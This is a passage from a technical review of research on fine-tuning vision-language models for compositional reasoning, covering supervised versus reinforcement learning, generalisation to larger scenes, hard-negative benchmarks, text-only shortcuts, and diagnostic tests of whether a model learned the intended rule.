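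The title overstates how separate the two methods are. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already gone through some supervised fine-tuning. Without that step it failed, because the model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. After too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rules. The model could also revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. With the same training budget, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new card values in the text version of the task by 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 points with ten.

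Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, tested whether a VLM can combine two skills it learned separately: adding up the areas of shapes in a picture, and finding the shape nearest to a given one. The combined question asks for the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour. They tested the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on this question.

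| Training on the separate skills | Text (%) | Images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 13.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 31.2 |

The supervised examples contained written reasoning, so missing reasoning steps can't explain the drop from 46.4% to 2.2% in text. Perhaps the model had learned two fixed routines and applied one of them whenever a question looked familiar.

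Reward also left most picture questions unsolved. Li and colleagues raised the score from 31.2% to 52.8% by having the model describe the picture before reasoning and by rewarding correct intermediate results. The description alone gave 28.0% and the intermediate rewards alone gave 39.6%, so the full gain required both. As in the table-reading experiments, describing the image helped when the training signal also supported the later steps.

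Training on text alone did little to improve answers about pictures. After supervised fine-tuning on text, the same model found the nearest shape in 99.8% of text questions but only 4.2% of picture questions. Park and colleagues got much better transfer from text, but their training also included simple pictures with text versions of them.

### Fixed prompts and harder puzzles

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent memorisation comes from training on one fixed prompt. They trained text-only models on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. If the training prompt always names the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the model can ignore that part of the prompt. It then keeps using those words when a new prompt tells it to answer with numbers.

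They checked this by giving the model a prompt with new names for the moves but scoring its answers by the old names. Scored this way, Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of the puzzles, compared with 98% under the original prompt. It could still solve the puzzles, and its only failure was in following the new instructions. Randomizing the names of the moves in each training example largely fixed this. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

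| Training | Ordinary Sokoban | Moves renamed as symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 1 |
| Written steps | 100 | 22 | 28 | 26 |
| Written steps, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 22 |

Varied prompts restored accuracy when moves were renamed but did not help with larger puzzles. Written steps did help with larger puzzles, although even the best combination solved well under half of them.

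Chen and colleagues also used fixed prompts, all of which said that the image showed three objects. The results on Sokoban suggest that their model may have learned to ignore both this number and the stated rule. Varying the wording might have stopped it from ignoring the rule, but that alone probably would not have taught it to apply the rule to five digits.

Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning if the data are right, but their comparison has weaknesses. The written steps came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task, keeping only its correct solutions. The supervised models were therefore imitating reasoning that reinforcement learning had helped produce. They also picked the best version of each model by its average score on the test conditions. Their reinforcement learning did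 not always work well either, since the Llama model they trained this way solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. On the five-card game, though, the same model scored 37% with reinforcement learning and 23% with supervised fine-tuning on varied prompts and written steps.

Only Lin and colleagues' study tests larger problems. Chu and colleagues always used four cards and changed the rules or the appearance. Li and colleagues used two to six shapes in both training and test pictures, and their combined question needs more steps but not more objects. The dispute therefore offers little evidence about which method would get a VLM trained on three objects to handle five.

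Reward alone may not teach the model the general rule, because a shortcut that is perfect on three objects earns the full reward on every training image. Once all eight answers to a question are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and comparing the answers does not favor the general rule over the shortcut. Reinforcement learning may still lead to a different solution, especially if the model writes out its reasoning, but the small scenes are still consistent with both the shortcut and the general rule.

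### Taller towers

Models fine-tuned on answers alone can sometimes transfer to larger scenes. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL to predict whether a tower of coloured blocks would fall. They used 10,000 pictures of towers with two to four blocks, with only yes or no as the target. At each height, about half the towers were stable, so the models couldn't do well by counting blocks.

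On new towers of two to four blocks, the models were right 68% to 83% of the time. Their accuracy fell as the towers grew to seven blocks but stayed above the original models' accuracy, which was close to chance.

A second group of models, trained on towers of five to seven blocks, did no better on those towers than the models trained on shorter ones. So most of the decline probably comes from tall towers being harder to judge, not from their absence in training. People were also less accurate on the taller towers, averaging about 67% on the shorter ones and 60% on the taller ones.

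The stability rule itself may help explain the transfer. A tower stands if, at every level, the combined centre of mass of the blocks above lies over the block below. Like the shape-and-colour rule, this is a large AND, so one bad level makes the tower fall. A model can also judge towers of any height with partial success from a rough impression of how crooked they look, whereas a rough impression of an XOR row is no help. The models scored below 85% even on familiar towers, so they may have learned little more than to judge roughly how crooked a tower looks.

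Transfer was even better on a related task. Each picture showed a pyramid of blocks with one red block, and the model had to say whether any other blocks would fall without it. Models trained on pyramids of 3 and 6 blocks improved about equally on pyramids of 10 and 15. The answer depends mainly on the red block and the blocks it supports, so the relevant part of the picture may be no more complicated in a larger pyramid.

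Changes in appearance hurt performance more than changes in height. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested the models on 100 photographs of real wooden towers with two to four blocks. When trained on drawn towers of the same heights, the larger model did better than chance only on the four-block towers.

### Counting in more realistic pictures

*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a study of counting, had more success with changes in appearance. The researchers first looked for the parts of a VLM that it uses to count. They ran the model on pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five, and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. If the answer changed from "three" to "five", the copied vectors carried the count. In Qwen2.5-VL, the count stayed in the visual tokens until about layer 15 and then moved to the last token of the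 prompt. Only 43 of the language model's 784 attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) had a substantial effect.

They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 simple pictures of 1 to 10 dots or coloured polygons, with only the number as the target. They added a second loss term to train certain layers to attend to the objects. They also concentrated the attention of the heads that mattered for counting on fewer tokens. The table shows how each addition changed accuracy on realistic generated images and on PixMo-Count, a set of real-world counting questions.

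| Training | Realistic generated images (%) | PixMo-Count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.48 | 58.79 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.78 | 61.67 |
| With the attention term | 82.34 | 63.32 |
| With the attention term and sharpened heads | 84.83 | 64.15 |

On both sets, more than half of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning with bare answers. The rest suggests that a signal about where to look can help more than answers alone. The generated set has only 180 images, so a gain of 11 points is about 20 more correct answers.

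The realistic images also contain 1 to 10 objects, like the training pictures. The model learned to count in drawings and applied this to cats and cars, but the experiment doesn't test whether it could count past 10. Pang and colleagues' tiny VLM counted perfectly up to 49 stones and failed at 50, so a model that counts well within one range can still fail just beyond it.

Training on counting also raised Qwen2.5-VL's average score on three general benchmarks by 1.54 points. Che and colleagues attribute this to shared attention heads, since the sets of heads most important for counting and for reasoning tasks overlapped by more than a third. Training the same way on colours and shapes brought no such gain.

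### Related tasks on the same towers

In the 2025 study, models trained to judge towers failed on the pyramid question and vice versa, although models trained on both tasks did well on both. Fine-tuning therefore does not seem to have taught the models something general about towers, since that knowledge should also have helped with other questions about them.

In a follow-up, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They used the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on three tasks, all with towers of two to four blocks. In the first, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In the second, the top block was out of place, and the model gave the distance to move it sideways. In the third, the block lay on the floor beside the tower, and the model gave the sideways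 distance to the tower's centre.

Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning brought the model close to the maximum reward of 20 on the tasks with a sideways distance, but neither method transferred reliably to the other tasks. A model trained with either method to move the top block scored about zero when the block lay on the floor. The required calculation was the same, and only the position of the block and the range of distances had changed.

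This result limits what we can conclude from the taller towers, because a model can extend an answer to more blocks without having learned a rule that it can use for anything else. The result also goes against a general claim that reward teaches rules and imitation doesn't. But the number of blocks stayed the same, so it is not evidence about larger scenes.

The models had the relevant information even before fine-tuning, since probes could read both the tower's stability and the top block's displacement from their internal vectors. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues caution that a few pixels along the middle of the picture reveal the stability, so the probes' success doesn't require any grasp of physics. In a test with Qwen2.5-VL, a model already trained to move the top block learned to judge stability in fewer training steps than the original model did. Something useful had carried over, but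 the model needed a little training on the new task to use it.

### Adding a few large scenes

Priming means adding a few large examples to a training set of small ones. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem applies to rules that agree on all the training data, and even one large example can separate such rules. A similar amount of extra training might be enough for larger scenes.

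For XOR, if short rows are padded to length five, 16,777,216 functions fit the three-digit rows. Each new five-digit row halves that number, so ten would leave 16,384. That is far too many to identify the rule by elimination, so the learner would still need a suitable inductive bias. But priming with a few long rows can rule out the specific wrong rules that a network is likely to learn. For example, the XOR of the first three digits has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten random five-digit rows.

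Priming could also remove the shape-and-colour shortcut, in which the model compares colours only when a shape is missing. No three-object scene contradicts this shortcut, but it has about a 3% chance of fitting ten random five-object scenes drawn from a set in which half are True. Without that balance, the model could learn to answer False whenever it sees five objects.

Training may not remove a shortcut even when some of the training examples contradict it. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 on five of the ten long rows. Each of these five has a loss of about 4.6, but together they add only 0.0023 to the average loss over 10,010 training images. The model could also remove this loss by memorising the ten rows. There are only 32 possible rows of five, so a larger number of long examples would soon cover most of them, and the five-digit test would then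 mostly use rows the model had seen in training.

A fair experiment would therefore prime with rows of five digits, test on rows of seven, and include a control model given the same number of extra three-digit images. Rows of two and four digits would also be worth adding, because the LSTMs that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on parity extended the rule when trained on a mixture of lengths but not when trained on rows of five alone.

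The long examples might not have to be pictures. Park and colleagues' model learned to solve most of the hard images in two of three tasks by training on only simple images and hard text examples. The text examples made up half of the training data, much more than priming normally involves, but text examples of XOR take almost no effort to produce. No one appears to have tried either kind of priming on the three tasks that Chen and colleagues used.

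## What gains on compositional benchmarks show

Developers often judge fine-tuning by a model's score on a compositional benchmark, which tests whether the model can identify how the objects, attributes and relations in an image fit together. For example, the model gets an image of a horse eating grass and has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The wrong caption is a hard negative: it mentions the same objects as the correct one and differs only in which eats which, so recognising the horse and the grass isn't enough to choose correctly.

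Most of these benchmarks test new combinations at a roughly constant scene size, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would cope better with larger scenes. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) cropped each photograph for the relation and attribute questions in their ARO benchmark to the smallest box that contained the two objects in the caption.

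Pearson, Wray and colleagues tested new combinations under tighter control in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025). Their rendered images contain exactly two objects, and the training set leaves out some pairings of colour and shape. For example, it includes red spheres and grey cubes, but red cubes appear only in the test. They fine-tuned CLIP, which encodes images and text separately and scores how well they match, and ViLT, which processes both in a single transformer. Each model then chose one of five labels, including hard negatives that mixed up the colours and shapes of the two objects.

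CLIP got 75% right on pairings of colour and shape from its training set and 23% on new pairings, where guessing gives 20%. ViLT got almost 100% on the familiar pairings and 83% on the new ones. When the labels described which of two shapes stood to the left or right, CLIP's accuracy fell from 72% on familiar arrangements to 35% on new ones, with large differences between training runs. The same CLIP models got 94% of the new arrangements right when they chose from three labels without added hard negatives, so they probably recognised the shapes but not their order. ViLT's 83% on new pairings is a success, but it is not evidence about images with three or five objects.

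### Captions as bags of words

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP and similar models often treat a caption as a bag of words, responding to its words but hardly to their order. In one test, models chose between two captions for a photograph, one of which swapped the adjectives, for example by calling a crouched cat open and an open door crouched. CLIP chose correctly on 62% of these questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model, BLIP, got 88% on them but only 56% on relations expressed by verbs, such as "eating".

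They trace this to contrastive training, in which the model receives a batch of images and captions and learns which belong together. For image i, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)) ]

where s(i, k) is the scaled similarity between image i and caption k, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The other captions usually describe very different scenes, so a model can find the right one without using word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in standard tests of matching images with captions, most models lost little accuracy.

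Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds a copy of each caption with two phrases or words swapped. If the model rates both captions equally similar to the image, the probability of the correct caption can't exceed one half, so the loss stays at 0.69 or more, however well the model recognises the objects. They also put similar-looking images in the same batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. Accuracy at choosing a photograph's original caption over four reordered versions rose from 46% to 86%.

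### Answering without the image

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a system could pass many of these tests without seeing the image. Benchmark designers had used simple programs to swap or replace words, which produced captions such as "olives and grapes inside a plate". Hsieh and colleagues took two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, and for each model always chose the caption it rated higher. On 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks, one of these methods beat the best CLIP models.

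SugarCrepe also introduces a benchmark of the same name, for which ChatGPT wrote fluent wrong captions. The researchers removed any that fit the image, then kept a subset in which neither plausibility nor grammar favoured the correct caption, so the blind methods scored about 50%. The table shows what hard-negative training achieved on captions in the older style and on SugarCrepe. In each row, training and test used the same kind of hard negative.

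| Wrong captions | Test | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | CLIP, hard negatives (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item replaced | older style | 77.1 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| One item replaced | SugarCrepe | 84.8 | 88.3 | 98.7 |
| Two items swapped | older style | 68.8 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Two items swapped | SugarCrepe | 70.8 | 76.2 | 99.5 |

On the older-style tests, training with hard negatives removed 76% of the errors for replaced items and 82% for swapped ones. On SugarCrepe it removed 23% and 18%, so the smaller gains there aren't just due to less room for improvement. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit clumsy wording. But the tests also differ in who wrote the wrong captions. The same program produced those in the older-style tests and the training data, while ChatGPT wrote those in SugarCrepe, and a change of source might reduce the gain even without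 clumsy wording. Either way, most of the improvement depended on how the wrong captions were made.

### Rejecting correct rewordings

A model that understands a caption should recognize when a change preserves its meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by adding a correct rewording to each question, such as "a brown dog grasping" for "a brown dog holding". A model passes only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one.

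DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP trained with hard negatives, scored the original caption higher than the wrong one in 87.6% of questions with replaced words, but it passed the stricter test in only 48.9%. Its average score was lower for correct rewordings (0.131) than for wrong captions (0.134).

Kamath and colleagues explain that every small alteration to a caption in the training data made it wrong, so the model could do well by detecting alterations. Like the shape-and-colour shortcut on three objects, this strategy works on all the training data because no training example contradicts it.

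Part of the drop from 87.6% to 48.9% comes from the stricter scoring, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 33.3%. The original CLIP lost 14.9 points, less than the 16.7 points lost by random guessing. Comparing the models on the stricter test alone is therefore more informative.

| Model | Replaced words (%) | Swapped phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 46.8 | 49.6 |
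| Seven earlier models trained with hard negatives | 44.5 to 55.9 | 45.4 to 61.6 |
| Trained with hard negatives and correct rewordings | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| People | 97 | 100 |

Five of the seven earlier models beat the original CLIP on replaced words, and six beat it on swapped phrases. Hard-negative training therefore helped, but far less than the usual scores suggested. Adding correct rewordings to the training data helped further on replaced words. However, learning to accept reordered phrases didn't make a model more tolerant of synonyms, or vice versa.

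### A controlled study of three model families

CLIP only scores captions, but *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested the same kind of training on VLMs that write answers. Its CompHall benchmark has 2,860 questions about spatial relations, colours, counts and part-whole relations, each with one correct answer and two hard negatives. For "Where is the person relative to the car?", the options are "right of", "left of" and "above". The study used 1,996 questions for training and 423 for the main test. The three models tested, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2, have seven or eight billion parameters and are much less capable than current ones.

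Chodavarapu added controls that many such studies lack. He replaced the images with a plain grey one, repeated the main training runs with three random seeds, and trained some versions on only certain types of question. On tests with two options, he asked every question with the options in both orders.

The grey images exposed a flaw in CompHall itself. On 500 additional part-whole questions, six models answered between 66% and 95% correctly without the image. Under one of two prompt wordings, all six did better with the grey image than with the real one. Common sense rules out many of the wrong answers, such as "The pants is wearing the man", just as it ruled out many captions in the older benchmarks.

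A second flaw was in the first version of the training loss. The loss gives each candidate answer a score s, the average log-probability of its tokens, and includes a penalty for each wrong answer that scores too close to the correct one:

max(0, 0.5 − s(correct) + s(wrong))

The first version of the loss averaged over the whole input, and 97% of the positions were placeholders for the image. The difference between correct and wrong answers was therefore only 0.004 on average, so the penalty stayed close to 0.5 whatever the answers were. Training with this loss reduced LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy on another benchmark, CV-Bench, from 63.1% to 12.6%. The damage was not visible on CompHall, where overall accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%.

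The corrected loss averages over only the answer tokens, which raises the average difference to 0.83. The table shows accuracy on CompHall before and after training with this loss on all four types of question.

| Model | Real image, before → after (%) | Grey image, before → after (%) | Points added by the image, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.5 → 51.1 | 39.2 → 44.6 | 9.3 → 6.5 |
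| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.0 → 59.8 | 39.0 → 42.6 | 14.0 → 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 52.2 → 52.6 | 45.9 → 48.8 | 6.3 → 3.8 |

Only LLaVA-NeXT improved significantly with the real image. The other two improved more without the image than with it, which suggests they mainly learned cues in the text of the questions and answers.

The hard negatives may not have mattered much. When Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-1.5 on the correct answers alone, it scored 51.3% on CompHall, compared with 51.5% when trained with the full loss and the same seed. He didn't report this comparison for LLaVA-NeXT, where the gains were larger.

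### Where the spatial gain came from

CV-Bench is a more independent test, because other researchers wrote its questions and Chodavarapu excluded images that also appear in CompHall. He used 555 two-option questions about spatial relations. The table gives accuracy averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | LLaVA-NeXT (%) | Idefics2 (%) |
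|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| All four types | 60.8 | 85.9 | 69.8 |
| Spatial only | 64.5 | 87.1 | 68.7 |
| The other three types | 57.6 | 66.1 | 66.1 |

Training on all four types raised accuracy by 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points. Testing only in the benchmark's original order would have shown gains of 6.7 points for LLaVA-1.5 and just 0.8 for Idefics2. Before training, Idefics2 scored 68.5% in the original order and 59.1% in the reversed order, and training mostly improved its score in the reversed order.

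We can also calculate how often a model was right in both orders. A model whose answer changes with the order is right exactly once, so we subtract half the share of inconsistent answers from the average accuracy. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 45% to 48%, Idefics2 from 47% to 52%, and LLaVA-NeXT from 49% to 80%.

LLaVA-NeXT's gain almost certainly depends on the image, because its accuracy with a grey image stayed near 50%. To test whether the model had only learned the direction words, Chodavarapu trained a version only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right". "Above" and "below" appeared only as wrong options, yet accuracy on CV-Bench questions about them rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all spatial questions. Training on 158 questions about above and below raised accuracy on left and right from 61.0% to 78.2%. So few examples seem more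 likely to have taught the model to use spatial information it already had than to see positions from scratch.

The held-out directions showed no gain on CompHall's questions. A model may have learned to reject words that were always wrong in training. Rejecting these words can't help or hurt on CV-Bench, because both options are held-out words. Pearson and colleagues suspect a similar effect in CLIP, because their version, trained only on correct labels, handled new combinations better than an earlier version also trained on wrong labels.

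LLaVA-NeXT's gain nearly disappeared on a true/false test of spatial relations. Training on spatial questions raised its accuracy on that test from 61.7% to 64.8% and left the other two models' accuracy unchanged. Chodavarapu concludes that the gain is largely tied to the multiple-choice format. But the two tests also differ in their images and in what they ask, so turning the CV-Bench questions themselves into true/false statements would test that conclusion better.

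Prompt layout alone can determine whether fine-tuning raises or lowers accuracy. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, trained a VLM to infer a rule from example images and apply it to a new one. When they tuned only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 90.2% with the layout used in training, but fell from 79.4% to 73.8% when the images were arranged differently in the prompt. Training small added weights throughout the model raised accuracy in both layouts, to 92.2% and 89.8% respectively.

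The three families in Chodavarapu's study thus learned different things:

- **LLaVA-1.5** learned a little about spatial relations and a good deal about the text of the questions. On CompHall's spatial questions, the real image added 8.8 points before training and nothing afterwards. The model also became too ready to agree. In a test where half the questions asked about objects that weren't in the image, its share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%.
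- **LLaVA-NeXT** learned to answer spatial questions from the image, including questions about directions that had never been correct answers in training.
- **Idefics2** improved modestly on CV-Bench but not on CompHall. Training on the other three question types gave it almost half as much improvement on CV-Bench as spatial training did, so only part of its gain was clearly spatial.

Counting is closer to the problem of larger scenes. Training on all four question types, including 701 counting questions, didn't improve counting accuracy on CV-Bench in any model family, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 48.2%. Oddly, training on spatial questions alone raised counting accuracy by about four points in the other two models.

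Chodavarapu varied scene size directly in only one experiment, with LLaVA-1.5 before fine-tuning. When asked whether a colour was present, the model answered 6% of questions incorrectly for pictures with one shape and 42% for pictures with five. He reports no such test after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how even LLaVA-NeXT, which improved greatly, would handle more objects.

### Training on the test set

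Testing a model with a grey image shows what it can already answer from the text, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in a benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers measure the latter before releasing a benchmark. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. Repeating this until each part has been held out once gives every question a blind score from a model that never trained on it.

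With Qwen2-7B as the text-only model, this raised the score on CV-Bench from 47.3 to 60.3, and on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, from 24.7 to 42.7. The patterns were often simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. Among CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, 64 offered a book as an option, and the book was correct in 60 of them. On MMMU, which tests academic knowledge, training hardly changed the score, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Success without images on MMMU seems to come from general knowledge.

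A model doesn't need access to the test set to learn such patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The higher score alone is therefore poor evidence of better vision. The model may still have learned more from the videos than the 1.6-point difference suggests, because it could have learned to answer the same questions both from the video and from patterns in the text.

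They then removed 54% of the questions, chosen by how predictable their answers were. On the remaining questions, the gains were 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without. The fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left that advantage unchanged on average.

The finding about CV-Bench doesn't undermine LLaVA-NeXT's spatial gain, since that model stayed near chance when given a grey image. But the same audit would be useful for tests that mix scene sizes. In the shape-and-colour task, the prompt states the number of objects, and the answer is less often True for larger random scenes, so a text-only model could do well.

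### Training on many kinds of misleading feature

The results on SpuriVerse are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on generated images with misleading features, and its accuracy on photographs with different misleading features more than doubled. An 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model improved almost as much, from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 points, slightly more than Qwen2.5-VL's did.

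The variety of misleading features in the training set seems to have been important. Yang and colleagues replaced different shares of the misleading images with ordinary ones, which also changed how many kinds of misleading feature the models saw. As the number of kinds increased, both models did better on unseen kinds and worse on ordinary questions. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity, because training sets with more kinds also had more misleading images.

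Two further results suggest that the gains don't come only from models learning to avoid the answer suggested by the most prominent feature, a possibility raised by the loss on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on real photographs with misleading features, one for each kind, raised its accuracy on unseen kinds from 35.2% to 45.6% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged at about 81%. A prompt that warned of misleading features and asked the model to describe them first raised accuracy from 37.9% to 51.6% without training, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly too. The model could evidently already ignore some of these features when told to look for them. The fine-tuning result is less certain than the prompting one because each test set had only about 25 photographs.

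The models fine-tuned on SpuriVerse were trained on roughly 87 kinds of misleading feature, so a new kind was another variation of something that had already varied in training. The training images for XOR, addition, and shape and colour, however, always contained three objects. A closer parallel to SpuriVerse would be to train on scenes of two, three, four and five objects and test on seven.

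## Tests of whether a model has learned the intended function

A model that answers correctly on scenes with three objects may have learned the intended function, memorised a table of answers, or learned a shortcut that always works on three objects. To distinguish these, a test must either use inputs on which they give different answers or examine how the model reaches its answer.

### Accuracy by scene size

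The basic test keeps the rule fixed and varies the number of objects. At every size, the generator should produce each answer equally often and draw the objects at the same resolution. Sizes two and four would be useful additions to those Chen and colleagues used. A model with a correct but error-prone procedure should find two digits easier than three, whereas a model that memorized a table of answers for three-digit rows would have no entry for two. Another control is a row of three digits in a frame wide enough for five. If accuracy falls there too, the unfamiliar format is part of the problem.

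High accuracy far beyond the training size rules out the possibility that a model has only memorized a table of small scenes, but the cause of a drop in accuracy can't be determined from the drop alone, even from its shape. Suppose a model adds each column correctly but carries only when the column's own two digits sum to 10 or more. It misses every carry that has to pass through a column summing to 9, so it would answer 501 instead of 601 for 254 + 347. On random numbers, it would score 91% with three digits and 83% with five. A model that used the correct procedure but made occasional independent mistakes could score 91% with three digits and 85% with five, which is a similar drop.

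### Resampling scenes of the same size

One can expose such a rule by keeping the scene size fixed and changing how often each kind of problem occurs, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two puzzle generators. For addition, the new test set could contain only three-digit problems in which a carry reaches a column whose digits sum to 9, which make up about 9% of random problems. The faulty adder would get all of them wrong, while a model that makes occasional mistakes would score about as well as usual.

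A drop in accuracy on resampled problems is strong evidence that the model has not learned the intended function, because the scenes are no larger than before. Zhang and colleagues could also rule out limited capacity as the cause, because a version of BERT with weights they set by hand solved every puzzle.

The test can't detect a rule that is right on every small scene. A table of all eight three-digit rows scores 100% on any mix of them, and so does the shape-and-colour shortcut that compares colours only when a shape is missing.

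### Scenes that the model reads correctly

In one test, the experimenter asks the same model to list the objects in each image and, in a separate prompt, to answer the task question. The experimenter then measures how accurate the answers are on the images where the list was completely correct. If the model fails because it misreads images, this accuracy should be high.

Calculating a model's accuracy on the images it lists correctly requires the results for each image, because overall percentages give only bounds. If the model lists a share c of the images correctly and answers a share a correctly, this accuracy lies between (a + c − 1)/c and a/c, within the limits of 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5-VL before fine-tuning on five-digit addition, a was 6.95% and c was 57.76%, so it solved at most about 12% of the problems it listed correctly. On seven-digit XOR, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

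Images that the model misreads also provide evidence. For example, the model may list "10110" as "10111" and answer 0, which is wrong for the image but right for the list. If its answers usually match its misreadings, it is probably applying the rule to what it reads.

One weakness is that the images the model reads correctly may just be the easy ones. Another is that a model fine-tuned to reply with a single digit may no longer write a list when asked. And a model that can list the objects correctly may still not read them all when it computes the answer.

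### The same problem as text

Replacing the picture with text such as "1, 0, 1, 1, 0" removes the need to read handwriting. If the model solves five-digit rows as text but not as images, it can apply the rule but has trouble reading the digits from the picture. If it fails on both, better vision alone won't help. The test must also include three-digit rows as text, because a model that fails even on those may just have lost the ability to handle this kind of prompt.

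Replacing a picture with text removes more than the need to read the picture, though. Madan and colleagues point out that a written sequence is already divided into symbols and in the right order, whereas in a picture the model has to find the objects and decide where to go next. A model could recognise every switch in a diagram and still lose track of where it is. Giving it the picture together with a correct written list, as Park and colleagues did with tables, doesn't fully solve this problem, but it keeps the visual input the same.

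Researchers can also separate the two steps during training. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, trained three kinds of system on visual logic puzzles. One learned to go straight from picture to solution. Another received the correct symbols and learned only to reason with them. The third learned both steps, using a module that refines its solution repeatedly and can do so more times on harder puzzles. Some test puzzles needed longer chains of inference than any in training.

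The first system's performance dropped sharply on these and other new puzzles, while the third did much better. In several cases, the third system compared favourably with the one that received correct symbols. Shahid and Rothe conclude that recognising the symbols is not enough for reasoning to generalise. But although they call the first system "grounding-only", its training included no check that it had identified the symbols correctly, so some of its failures may be misreadings. Their three-page abstract also gives no accuracies, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

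### Changing one object at a time

A single-change test compares the model's answers to two images that differ in one object. For XOR, changing any digit must change the answer. For example, the row "10110" has an XOR of 1, and changing its fourth digit makes the XOR 0. A model that computes only x₁x₂x₃, the XOR of the first three digits, fails this test because it gives the same answer for both rows.

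| Row | Digit changed | Correct answer | Answer from the first three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 00110 | first | 0 | 1 |
| 11110 | second | 0 | 1 |
| 10010 | third | 0 | 1 |
| 10100 | fourth | 0 | 0 |
| 10111 | fifth | 0 | 0 |

The model's answer changes in three of the five cases, and it ignores the digits changed in the other two. Its accuracy over all 32 rows is 50%, the same as guessing would give. The next table shows how often, in percent, different models would change their answer when each digit changes.

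| Model | Accuracy | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of all five digits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| XOR of the first three | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same answer | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| XOR of all five, misreading 10% of digits | 66 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

The last row assumes that misreadings are independent and that the model reads the unchanged digits the same way in both images. The second assumption is plausible if the experimenter uses the same handwriting for those digits in both.

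There are 80 pairs of five-digit binary rows that differ in one digit. If the model's answer changes in all 80, its answers must match either XOR or its opposite on every row of five. This is because any row can be reached from "00000" by changing one 0 to a 1 at a time. The answer flips at each step, so it depends only on whether the number of ones is odd or even. One correct answer then settles which of the two functions it is. However, a model that had memorized all 32 answers would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the model would be right on rows of seven.

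The other tasks need different changes. In the addition task, raising a digit in the hundreds column by one must raise the sum by exactly 100. In the shape-and-colour task, recolouring one of two matching squares in a True scene must change the answer to False, but recolouring the only square in a scene must not change the answer. Testing changes that shouldn't affect the answer is as important as testing those that should, since a model can also fail by reacting to every change.

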